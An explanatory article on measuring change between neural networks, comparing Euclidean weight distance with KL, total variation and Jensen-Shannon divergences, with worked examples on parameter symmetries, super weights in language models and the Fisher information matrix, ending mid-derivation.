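# Measuring change in a neural network: distance between weights and divergence between outputs

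## What counts as a change in a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these weights until the function does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a text. Engineers usually change a network again after first training it. They train it further on new data, compress it so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or try to remove a fault. After each change, they want to know how much the new version differs from the old, and the answer depends on whether they compare the weights or the outputs.

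We can write the weights as one long list, the vector θ. A network with a billion weights is a point in a space of a billion dimensions, and training moves the point. For a given θ, the network maps an input x to an output distribution, a set of probabilities over the possible outputs that sum to 1. The possible outputs are classes for an image classifier and tokens (words and word fragments) for a language model. Both kinds of network usually turn raw scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. To write a longer response, a language model draws one token, appends it to the text so far and repeats. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

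A network's representations can change, as well as its weights and outputs. Representations are the activations that each layer computes from an input and passes to the next layer. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, surveyed ways to compare representations and outputs, and stressed that each comparison gives only a partial view. Two networks can reach nearly the same outputs through dissimilar representations. If their outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. Outputs are easier to compare because they have a fixed meaning. Class 3 is "dog" in both networks, but neuron 3 in a middle layer has no agreed role, so anyone comparing activations must first decide which reorderings or rotations to ignore.

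### Distance between weights

For two weight vectors θ and θ′, the Euclidean distance is the length of their difference:

‖θ − θ′‖ = √( Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)² )

This is a distance in the strict mathematical sense. It is zero only when the vectors are equal, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct route from θ to θ′ is never longer than a detour through a third point. It also takes little compute, since it doesn't require running the network or choosing inputs.

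A problem with the distance between weights is that it counts every weight equally, whatever that weight does. In *Lecture 3* of a University of Toronto course on neural network training, Grosse (2022) told students that this distance "isn't very meaningful, since neural nets are complicated nonlinear functions", and proposed comparing the functions instead. Some changes of weights, called parameter symmetries, do not affect the function at all. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) gives the example of reordering the filters in one layer of an image network and adjusting the neighbouring layers to match.

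### Divergence between outputs

Let p and q be two distributions over the same set of outcomes. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951, is

KL(p||q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

with the sum running over all outcomes y. For each outcome one takes the ratio of the two probabilities and then its logarithm, and averages the results using the probabilities in p. The total is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. It is infinite if p gives some probability to an outcome that q rules out. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; one nat is about 1.44 bits, the unit that goes with logarithms to base 2. All values below are in nats unless they say otherwise.

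Two other measures recur in the literature. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p,q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

It also equals the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to any single event, and it always lies between 0 and 1. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) uses both TV and KL to track how the settings that govern token choice reshape a language model's distribution. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares p and q with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

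JS(p,q) = ½ KL(p||m) + ½ KL(q||m)

JS is always finite because m is nonzero wherever p or q is, and it never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

A pair of coins shows how these behave. Let p be a fair coin, (0.5, 0.5), and q a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100, (0.99, 0.01). Then

KL(p||q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

KL(q||p) = 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

The KL divergence between the two coins is two and a half times as large in one direction as in the other. Their total variation distance is 0.49 and their Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.19 in both directions.

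Mathematicians call KL a divergence and not a distance because of this asymmetry and because it breaks the triangle inequality. For three bell curves (Gaussian distributions) with standard deviation 1 and means 0, 1 and 2, the KL divergence is 0.5 between each neighbouring pair but 2 between the outer pair, twice the sum of the two shorter steps. Grosse (2021) points out in *Chapter 3* of the notes for the same course that KL is more like a squared distance, though its square root does not satisfy symmetry or the triangle inequality either.

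The KL divergence between an original model π0 and a changed model π depends on the order of the arguments. Forward KL, KL(π0||π), averages over the original model's outputs, while reverse KL, KL(π||π0), averages over the changed model's outputs. Suppose the original model gives some answer 1 percent of the time and further training raises that to 50 percent. As in the coin example, forward KL is 0.64 and reverse KL is 1.61. Reverse KL is larger because that answer makes up half of the outputs in its average, and the original model rarely gave it.

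### What the number means in practice

KL(p||q) measures the average evidence that an outcome drawn from p gives for p over q. The evidence from a single outcome y is the log-likelihood ratio, log(p(y)/q(y)), and it adds up over independent draws. An observer needs about 6.9 nats to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. The expected evidence reaches that level after four or five tosses if the coin is fair, but after about eleven if it is biased, because tails is strong evidence for the fair coin and the biased coin almost never lands tails.

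The link to testing is exact for large samples. If an observer accepts a small fixed chance of wrongly rejecting p, the best test's chance of mistaking q for p falls roughly as e^(−n·KL(p||q)) after n draws. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) gives this as a reason to compare models by a version of KL that sums the two directions. It also gives a second reason, which is that merging outcomes can never increase the divergence. For example, if a user cares only whether an answer amounts to yes or no, the divergence between the two models' yes/no distributions is at most the divergence between their full distributions over answers.

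KL also measures wasted code length. An efficient code gives short codewords to common outcomes and long ones to rare outcomes, so a code built for the wrong distribution uses more bits than necessary on average. Encoding a fair coin takes 1 bit per toss. A code designed for the biased coin would use an average of about 3.33 bits per fair toss. The excess of 2.33 bits is KL(p||q), the same 1.61 nats expressed in bits.

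### Equal steps, unequal effects

The simplest case in which parameter distance and divergence disagree has a single moving parameter. Two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means μ₁ and μ₂ have

KL = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2σ²)

in either direction. Let the means differ by 1. The parameter-space distance is then 1, whatever σ may be. With σ = 10 the KL divergence is 1/200, or 0.005. With σ = 0.1 it is 1/0.02, or 50, which is ten thousand times as much. In the wide case the curves overlap almost completely (TV is about 0.04) and an observer would need some 1,400 draws to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. In the narrow case a single draw all but settles the matter. Grosse (2013), in *Fisher information*, draws the general lesson for this family: the larger σ is, the less a given change of parameters does to the distribution.

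The parameter distance also depends on units. If the means are lengths, expressing them in centimetres instead of metres raises the distance from 1 to 100. The KL divergence does not change, because σ grows by the same factor. Grosse calls KL "intrinsic" because its formula uses only the probabilities, not the parameters that determine them.

### From one input to a whole network

A network has a separate output distribution for every input, so a comparison of two networks needs a set of probe inputs x₁, …, x_N and an average over them:

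KL(π0||π) = (1/N) Σᵢ KL( π0(·|xᵢ) || π(·|xᵢ) )

The value therefore depends on the probe inputs as well as the two models, and a value of zero shows only that the models agree on those inputs. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) defines the divergence between language models in this way, first for one prompt and then averaged over a distribution of prompts. It represents 552 public models as vectors whose squared Euclidean distances approximate that average, provided the models are close enough. The entries of these vectors are log-probabilities of fixed responses, so the Euclidean distance between them tracks behaviour, which the Euclidean distance between weights need not do.

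KL divergence is also convenient for text because the divergence between two distributions over whole responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, credit this chain rule with making KL the default among practitioners, since TV does not split into per-token terms in the same way.

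### What a small divergence guarantees

A small KL divergence puts a ceiling on total variation. This is Pinsker's inequality:

TV(p,q) ≤ √( KL(p||q) / 2 )

TV is symmetric, so the bound holds with KL taken in either direction. For the two coins, the bound is 0.90 in one direction and 0.56 in the other, while the actual TV is 0.49.

The practical consequence concerns averages. Let f be any quantity that depends on the output and whose size never exceeds M: a quality score, say, or an indicator that equals 1 when a response is harmful and 0 otherwise. The average of f under p and its average under q differ by at most M Σ|p(y) − q(y)|, which is 2M·TV. Pinsker's inequality turns this into

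|average of f under p − average of f under q| ≤ M √( 2 KL(p||q) )

At a KL of 0.005, the average of any score between −1 and 1 can shift by at most 0.1. The guarantee covers every bounded quantity, including those nobody has thought to measure. It also holds when the shift and the KL are averaged across probe inputs, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. The bound stops being useful once KL reaches 2, where it equals 2M, the largest possible difference for a score between −M and M.

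A small TV does not guarantee a small KL. If one distribution gives a probability of 0.001 to a token that the other excludes, the KL can be infinite even when the TV is very small. This happens in ordinary use, because the software that runs language models often restricts sampling to the k most likely tokens, and the cut can fall in slightly different places. Price and colleagues measured the effect with two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang, running the same small Qwen model with exactly the same weights, so the distance between the weights was zero. On responses of 500 tokens to their reference prompt, the TV was 0.586. Someone who knew both distributions and saw one response from a program picked by coin flip could name the program about 79 percent of the time. About half of that TV came from responses containing a token that one program had cut off, where a KL estimate would be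 infinite. When the researchers rescored the same responses in batches of a different size, the TV fell to 0.36 in one case and 0.42 in another.

### The argument as two claims

The case for measuring change by divergence makes two claims, and they need separate evidence.

One claim is that distance between weights is an unreliable guide to how much a network's behaviour has changed. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, warned that a change in parameters "might serve as a poor proxy for the change in the function", and noted that nobody had tested how well the two correspond. The Gaussians and the reordered filters prove that the proxy can fail. They don't show how often it fails among the networks that people actually compare, which usually share a starting point and differ by a modest amount of training. If weight distance ranked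 those networks in much the same order as the change in their outputs, the claim would still be true but would matter little in practice.

The other claim is that divergence between output distributions measures change better. This does not follow from the weakness of weight distance, and it combines a preference for comparing outputs rather than weights with a preference for KL over other ways of comparing outputs. Benjamin and colleagues compare outputs without KL, using an ordinary squared-difference distance between functions. Grosse, who recommends comparing functions, tells students that there is "nothing that special" about the Fisher metric (the form KL takes for very small changes) for neural networks, and that most algorithms could use another measure on the outputs. The strongest evidence against divergence would be a network that has changed in some way that matters, on rare inputs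 or in its internal workings, while its divergence on the probe inputs stays close to zero.

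## How can distant weights give the same outputs, and close weights different ones?

A network with only two weights can show both effects. It multiplies an input x by a weight w, passes the result through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), multiplies by a second weight a, and converts the resulting score into the probability of answering "yes":

p(x) = σ(a · relu(w · x))

The ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is the form softmax takes when there are two possible outputs. In the Gaussian examples, σ was a standard deviation.

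With weights (w, a) = (1, 1), an input of x = 3 gives a score of 3 and a probability of 0.953. Moving the weights to (100, 0.01), a distance of about 99, leaves the score at 0.01 × 300 = 3. The two changes cancel in the same way at every other input, so the KL divergence from the original is zero. Moving from (1, 1) to (1, −1) covers a distance of only 2, about a fiftieth as far, but the score at x = 3 becomes −3 and the probability falls to 0.047, which reverses the answer. The KL divergence at that input is about 2.7 nats in either direction.

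### Reordering hidden units

A wider network of the same type has n hidden units, each with its own pair of weights, and adds up their contributions:

score = a₁ relu(w₁x) + … + aₙ relu(wₙx)

The order of a sum doesn't matter, so swapping one unit's weights with another's in the same layer doesn't change the network's function. If unit 1 has weights (2, 1) and unit 2 has weights (−1, 3), the swap moves the weight vector by √26, or about 5.1. A layer of n units has n! orderings, which for 512 units is a number with 1,167 digits. Each layer can be reordered independently, so the total number of orderings is the product of the layers' counts. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) credit Robert Hecht-Nielsen with observing in 1990 that these swaps preserve the function.

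Reordering the units doesn't change the output because the network applies the same activation function to each one. Mixing units, for example by replacing two of them with their sum and difference, changes the activation function's inputs and so usually changes the output.

If a layer's weights average about zero, randomly reordering its neurons moves the weight vector by about 1.4 times its own length, which is as far as replacing the weights with unrelated numbers of the same size. Nothing makes two training runs that start from different random weights arrive at the same order, so much of the distance between them may come from the ordering alone.

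### Rescaling around a ReLU

For any positive number c, relu(cz) = c · relu(z). Multiplying w by c and dividing a by c therefore leaves the output unchanged, as in the move to (100, 0.01). The networks equivalent to (1, 1) lie along the curve wa = 1 with w positive. This curve is infinitely long, so two networks that compute the same function can be any distance apart. Each hidden unit has its own c, so the weights of a layer of n units can move in n independent directions without changing the outputs.

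Points far along the same curve are also close to points that compute a different function. The points (c, 1/c) and (c, −1/c) compute the same functions as (1, 1) and (1, −1) respectively, but they are only 2/c apart. At c = 100 the distance is 0.02, and the KL divergence between their outputs at x = 3 is still 2.7 nats.

Other activation functions allow fewer weight changes that preserve the outputs. With tanh, besides reordering units, one can only flip the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together. GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU and used in many transformers, allows only reordering (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*).

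This rescaling undermined a popular explanation of why trained networks do well on new data. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a network generalizes well when training ends in a flat minimum, a setting of the weights around which the loss rises slowly. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that rescaling by c multiplies the curvature of the loss in the direction of a by c². At (100, 0.01) that curvature is 10,000 times what it is at (1, 1), although the two networks are the same function and make the same errors on new data. Rescaling can make any minimum with nonzero curvature arbitrarily sharp. Flatness can also be defined as the volume of the surrounding region with nearly the same loss, but that volume is infinite for every minimum, so it cannot rank them.

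Flatness may still be relevant to generalization, but the result shows that a measure of flatness can explain how networks behave only if it gives the same value to networks that compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues contrasted the usual measures with KL divergence, which meets this requirement.

### Changes of basis inside an attention head

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, represents each token as a vector and updates it using the vectors of other tokens. Components called attention heads do this work. A head has four weight matrices. Three of them turn a token's vector x into a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. The head scores how relevant token j is to token i by multiplying i's query with j's key:

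score = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

After a softmax over the scores, the head averages the values with these weightings and applies the fourth matrix, W_O, to the result.

Only the product W_Qᵀ W_K affects an attention head's scores. Let M be any invertible matrix of the head's dimension. Replacing W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K leaves the product unchanged, because M and its inverse cancel. On the output side, only the product W_O W_V matters, so replacing W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ has no effect for any invertible N. In other words, the head's internal vectors can be written in any coordinate system, provided both matrices in each pair use the same one.

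If each query and key has d entries, M has d² free entries, or 16,384 for the common size of 128. Some accounts mention only rotations on the query-key side. For instance, *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) applies the same matrix to both W_Q and W_K, which preserves the score only if that matrix is a rotation or reflection. These are a special case of the invertible matrices in the survey by Zhao and colleagues.

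### How the rest of the architecture limits these symmetries

Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results, don't break these symmetries as long as they change along with the weights. If a unit moves, its bias must move with it, and if its incoming weights are scaled, its bias must be scaled by the same factor. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes biases, layer normalization and the residual connection in its derivation for attention heads. The rotations still leave a head's output unchanged, because they cancel inside the head.

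Position encodings can remove much more of the freedom to change basis. Many language models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score becomes qᵀ R k, where the rotation R depends on how far apart the two tokens are. A change of basis M now preserves the score only if it commutes with every such R. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives that, if all the pairs rotate at different speeds, M can only apply one rotation and one scaling to each pair, which leaves d free numbers instead of d². *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that attention with RoPE has no further symmetries on the query-key side. Values and outputs keep their full freedom because RoPE does not act on them.

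Many models also let several query heads share one key head and one value head, an arrangement known as grouped-query attention. All the heads in a group then have to change basis together. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives the formula for the combined effect on queries and keys. For a layer with 32 query heads of size 128, the numbers of free dimensions are:

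| Attention layer | Query-key | Value-output |
|---|---|---|
| Without RoPE | 524,288 | 524,288 |
| With RoPE | 4,096 | 524,288 |
| With RoPE and 8 shared key-value heads | 1,024 | 131,072 |

If the token vectors have 4,096 entries, the last row amounts to about 0.3 percent of the layer's 42 million attention weights. That is a small share of the directions in which the weights can move, but they can move any distance along them. *GaugeQuant* (2026) chooses value-output rotations that make a model easier to store at low precision. It doesn't change the query-key rotations because RoPE allows too few of them to help.

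With residual connections, each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, which all later layers read. Any change of basis in this stream therefore has to use the same matrix in every layer. Normalization restricts which matrices work. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotations and reflections preserve but other changes of basis generally do not. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, a step that even rotations generally don't preserve. Theus and colleagues make rotations usable again by folding the subtraction and the learned scale factors into the neighbouring weights, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

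Normalization can also add a symmetry. If it directly follows a layer's weights, multiplying those weights by a positive constant doesn't change the network's outputs, because the normalization divides the constant out.

### Networks that agree without an exact symmetry

Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, tanh networks that compute the same function differ only by reordering and sign changes. ReLU networks can have further, hidden symmetries. For most other architectures, nobody knows whether the known symmetries cover every case.

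Many more networks give the same outputs if we compare them only on particular inputs. When w is negative, the two-weight network gives 0.5 for every positive x, whatever a is, so the weights (−1, 1) and (−50, 7) give the same output on every positive probe input. But at x = −1, the first gives a probability of 0.73 and the second gives almost exactly 1.

Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, show how to change the weights of a network with one hidden layer while keeping its outputs on k probe inputs exactly the same. The hidden layer must have more than k units. They pick k units whose activations on the probe inputs form an invertible matrix, change the weights of all the other units freely, and then solve a set of linear equations for new outgoing weights on the chosen k units. Outputs on other inputs can change.

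Ordinary training can produce nearly equivalent networks. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers from different random seeds, each with two layers and about 500,000 weights. The models used 128 numbers computed from an elliptic curve to predict whether the curve's rank, a measure of how many rational solutions it has, was 0 or 1. On test curves, pairs of models gave the same answer 99.2 percent of the time on average, and every pair agreed at least 98.8 percent of the time.

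Konda then tested whether the models were also close in weight space by measuring accuracy at 21 points along the straight line between each pair of weight vectors. The barrier is 1 minus the lowest accuracy on the line. Over the 1,225 pairs, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.556. The lowest accuracy on the line therefore averaged about 44 percent, which is worse than guessing, although the models at both ends scored about 99 percent.

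A barrier can arise between networks that compute exactly the same function, so it is not a measure of distance. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both give a score of 3 at x = 3, but their midpoint, (50.5, 0.505), gives 76.5. Konda did not reorder or rescale the units before drawing lines between the networks, so the barriers do not distinguish real differences from differences in how the units are numbered or scaled.

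The 99.2 percent agreement between models is weaker evidence of a common solution than it looks, because two models that are each right 99.1 percent of the time would agree on about 98.2 percent of the curves even if their errors were independent. The observed figure implies that a typical pair shares somewhat more than half of its errors, which is still evidence of a common solution. Models can also agree on answers while their output distributions differ. If one model gives "rank 1" a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.99, their answers agree, but the KL divergence from the first to the second is about 1.6 nats. Konda compared answers, so the study doesn't establish how far the models' probabilities diverge.

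### Aligning networks before comparing them

A defender of weight distance can reply that numbering and scale are artefacts that a fair comparison should remove first. In the two-weight network, this is easily done by rescaling each network until w and a have the same size. The weights (100, 0.01) become (1, 1), at distance zero from the original, and (1, −1) stays at distance 2. One has to bring both networks to this standard form or hold one of them fixed, because letting both rescale freely to minimize the distance would bring (1, 1) and (1, −1) arbitrarily close together, as described above.

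To compare real networks, researchers hold one fixed and look for the equivalent version of the other nearest to it. With a single hidden layer, finding the best reordering means pairing the n units of one network with the n units of the other so that the total difference between their weights is as small as possible. The Hungarian algorithm solves this exactly. For rotations inside attention heads, Zhang and colleagues derived a closed-form solution. With many layers, the best choice for one layer depends on the choices for others, so finding the exact optimum becomes intractable, and practical methods improve one layer at a time.

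Theus and colleagues tested how well alignment works on transformers. They trained small vision transformers on the labelled image sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two small GPT-2-style language models on books. All the models had six layers. The barrier here is the largest amount by which the loss along the line between two networks exceeds the weighted average of the two networks' own losses.

| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
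|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations of the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The learned methods train the alignment, adjusting the reorderings and rotations until a blend of the two networks performs well on the task. The best of them removed the barrier entirely for the vision models and about nine tenths of it for the language models. This is good evidence for the defender's reply. Much of the separation between independently trained transformers in weight space comes from differences in numbering and orientation, and reordering alone is not enough to remove it.

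Still, the 0.41-nat barrier that remains in the language models makes perplexity, the exponential of the loss, about 1.5 times as high at the worst point of the line as at its ends. The alignment that reduces the barrier this far uses training data and the loss on the outputs, so it doesn't compare weights alone. Matching weights without any data leaves barriers of 0.36 to 1.57. The absence of a barrier means only that the average loss stays low along the line. The networks at its two ends are still some distance apart, and they can give different answers to the same question while having the same average loss.

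Removing symmetries also discards something real, because equal networks do not respond equally to further training. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) states as its main result that no standard optimizer treats equivalent versions of a transformer alike. The two-weight network shows why. Suppose the correct answer at x = 3 is "no", and take one step of ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. From (1, 1), the score falls from 3 to 2.83. From (100, 0.01), the gradient for a is a hundred times as large and acts on a much smaller weight, and the score falls from 3 to about −854. Someone who wants to predict how a network will train next therefore has a reason to look at the raw weights. (Someone who wants to merge two networks by averaging them has another.)

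### Why a small change of weights can have a large effect

Alignment helps when comparing networks from separate training runs. It helps much less in the more common case of comparing a network with an altered copy of itself, because further training usually leaves the units in their original order, and setting a few weights to zero always does. In these cases, distance can still fail to reflect how much the outputs changed, because some weights affect the outputs far more than others.

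The Jacobian describes this sensitivity. It is the table of derivatives of each score with respect to each weight, and for a small step it converts a change of weights into a change of scores:

change in scores ≈ Jacobian × change in weights

The two-weight network has one score, a·w·x when w and x are positive, so its Jacobian with respect to (w, a) is (ax, wx). At x = 3 this is (3, 3) for the weights (1, 1) and (0.03, 300) for the weights (100, 0.01). Lowering a by 0.01 in the first network moves the score from 3 to 2.97, and the KL divergence is about 0.00002 nats. In the second network, the same step makes a zero and drops the probability from 0.953 to 0.5, and the KL divergence is 0.50 nats, about 25,000 times as large. Some steps have no effect to first order, such as raising w and lowering a by equal amounts from (1, 1). Their directions have zero length under the Fisher information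 matrix.

Even with the network in its standard form, equal distances between weights can give very different divergences. With both weights equal to s, raising s from 1 to 1.1 covers a distance of 0.14 and gives a KL divergence of 0.007 nats at x = 3. Raising s from 3 to 3.1 covers the same distance, but the probability was already so close to 1 that the divergence is about two trillionths of a nat. No symmetry remains in this form, and most of the difference comes from the curved function that converts scores to probabilities.

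In a deep network, the derivative of the outputs with respect to a single weight is the activation that the weight multiplies times the sensitivity of the outputs to the sum that the weight contributes to. If both are very large, changing one weight among billions can affect the outputs more than changing thousands of others.

### Super weights in language models

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found individual weights, which they call super weights, that strongly affect the outputs of widely used language models. Setting one of them to zero in Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights, raised perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211, cut average accuracy on a group of question-answering and reasoning tests from 70 to 35 percent, and made the model produce gibberish. As a control, they kept that weight and set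 7,000 other very large ones to zero, including some larger than the super weight. Perplexity rose only to 6.08, and average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

The control, which changed 7,000 other weights, moved the weight vector further but did far less damage. Changing the single weight lowered the average log-probability of human-written text by 5.4 nats per token, compared with 0.07 for the 7,000 others. These figures average the same log-ratio of probabilities as a KL divergence, but they are not KL divergences because the average is over human-written text, not the original model's outputs.

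The mechanism matches the two factors in the derivative. The super weight sits in an early layer, where the incoming activation is already unusually large. Multiplying the weight by that activation produces an enormous activation in one coordinate of the residual stream, and the residual connections carry it unchanged through the later layers. One effect is to lower the probability of very common words. Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81 percent. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9 percent. The large activation is only part of the explanation, because Yu and colleagues recovered only about 42 percent of the lost accuracy when they removed the weight but restored the activation by hand.

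Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on five models using the locations that Yu and colleagues had published, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951. The largest weights in that model have a magnitude of about 0.83, so zeroing two of them moves the model a distance of at most 1.2. In five other models, zeroing weights had no measurable effect. Zeroing the two largest weights in the relevant layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B left its perplexity at 12.21, although the larger of the two, at 1.20, was bigger than any weight in OLMo-1B.

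Subramanian and colleagues give only weak evidence for their conclusion that super weights are not universal. In the five unaffected models, they picked the weights by size, whereas the original method uses spikes in the activations. The null results show that a weight's size does not reveal its importance, but those models may still have super weights.

The study also trained only 100 super weights in OLMo-1B, with every other weight frozen. Accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from 60.7 to 25.3 percent, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers instead raised accuracy from 60.7 to 64.2 percent, although that control was run only once.

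Other architectures seem to vary in how much they depend on single weights. Mixture-of-experts models divide their layers into many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a handful of experts that these models depend on heavily. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for single weights with the same effect in several mixture-of-experts models and found them only in Qwen3-MoE, inside the experts that the earlier paper identified. The other models still wrote coherent text with every candidate weight removed.

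A compressed weight matrix can be close to the original and still behave differently. Low-rank compression replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones, and the standard method picks the product nearest to the original in Euclidean distance. One extreme entry adds little to that distance, so the method tends to lose it. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) reports that restoring a single super weight required a rank of at least 1,500, which loses much of the saving from compression. The paper also reports that activations were just as hard to restore in a layer with no super weight, so the mismatch between Euclidean error and effect is not limited to super weights.

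## How does KL divergence define a distance on the weights?

The Jacobian converts a small change of weights into a change of logits, but the same change of logits can alter the output probabilities a great deal at one point and hardly at all at another. KL divergence accounts for both effects. For small steps, it reduces to a formula for length in weight space that uses the Fisher information matrix F in place of the Euclidean rule that every weight counts equally.

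### Deriving the Fisher matrix

Take a single input, and write p(y; θ) for the probability that a network with weights θ gives to output y. Move the weights by a small step δ. The divergence from the old distribution to the new one, KL(θ||θ+δ) for short, is the average of log p(y; θ) − log p(y; θ+δ) over outputs from the old distribution. A Taylor expansion approximates the second logarithm by its value, slope and curvature at θ:

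log p(y; θ+δ) ≈ log p(y; θ) + s(y)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀH(y)δ

The vector s(y) is the gradient of log p(y; θ), with one entry for each weight. Statisticians call it the score vector, although it is unrelated to the raw scores that softmax takes as input. H(y) is the matrix of second derivatives. Substituting the expansion gives

KL(θ||θ+δ) ≈ −(average of s)ᵀδ − ½ δᵀ(average of H)δ

The first term is zero. Because s(y) equals ∇p(y)/p(y), its average under p(y) is the gradient of Σ p(y), which is zero as the probabilities always sum to 1. This is expected, since KL is never negative and equals zero at δ = 0, so it has a minimum there and its slope is zero.

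For the second term, differentiate s(y) once more:

H(y) = ∇²p(y)/p(y) − s(y)s(y)ᵀ

The first part averages to zero for the same reason as before. Only the outer product of the score vector with itself remains:

KL(θ||θ+δ) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = average of s(y)s(y)ᵀ

Garg, Kolhe and colleagues give a short version of this proof in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) and note that the error shrinks faster than the square of the step's length.

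The product s(y)ᵀδ is the first-order change in the log-probability of y. So δᵀFδ is the average square of this change, and the KL divergence is about half of δᵀFδ. For a softmax output, the KL divergence is also about half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the current probabilities. If every logit rises by the same amount, this variance is zero and the probabilities don't change.

Reversing the arguments gives the same formula to second order. KL(θ+δ||θ) measures a step of −δ from the new weights, so it is about ½ δᵀFδ with F taken at θ+δ. This F differs from F at θ by an amount proportional to δ, so the two divergences differ only by third-order terms. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) uses one order of the arguments and *Revisiting natural gradient for deep networks* (Pascanu and Bengio, 2013) uses the other, and both arrive at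 the same F.

Each input has its own F, and we average these over the probe inputs. Computing the average doesn't require correct answers, because the outputs y come from the model itself. Pascanu and Bengio point out that we can therefore use unlabelled data, or choose inputs that give more weight to the cases we care about.

### A step of 1 in two places

The smallest example has a single parameter, the logit z of a yes/no answer, with p = σ(z) as the probability of "yes". The score is 1 − p for "yes" and −p for "no", so

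F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

At z = 0 the model gives each of the two answers a probability of 50 percent, and F is 0.25. At z = 8 it gives one answer a probability of 99.97 percent, and F is 0.000335. The table compares the formula's values with the exact divergences, in nats.

| Step in the logit | ½ δᵀFδ | KL(old‖new) | KL(new‖old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
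| 0 to 0.1 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 8 to 9 | 0.000168 | 0.000123 | 0.000089 |
| 8 to 8.1 | 0.00000168 | 0.00000162 | 0.00000157 |

A step of 1 from z = 8 changes the distribution about a thousand times less than the same step from z = 0, although the parameter-space distance is 1 in both cases. The approximation also overstates the forward KL by 36 percent for the step from z = 8, compared with 4 percent from z = 0, because the formula treats F as constant along the step. F is at its maximum at zero and changes slowly nearby, but it falls by almost two thirds between 8 and 9. Shortening the step to 0.1 brings all three figures close together in both places.

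### Why the length survives a change of coordinates

One can describe a coin by its logit or by its probability of heads. Switching between the two is a reparameterization, and a sound measure of change should not depend on it. Let φ be the new coordinates and R the matrix of derivatives of φ with respect to θ, which must be invertible. A small step δ in the old coordinates is the step Rδ in the new ones. By the chain rule, the old score vector is Rᵀ times the new one, so the new Fisher matrix is

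F_φ = (Rᵀ)⁻¹ F_θ R⁻¹

The squared length of the step in the new coordinates is then

(Rδ)ᵀ F_φ (Rδ) = δᵀ Rᵀ(Rᵀ)⁻¹ F_θ R⁻¹R δ = δᵀF_θδ

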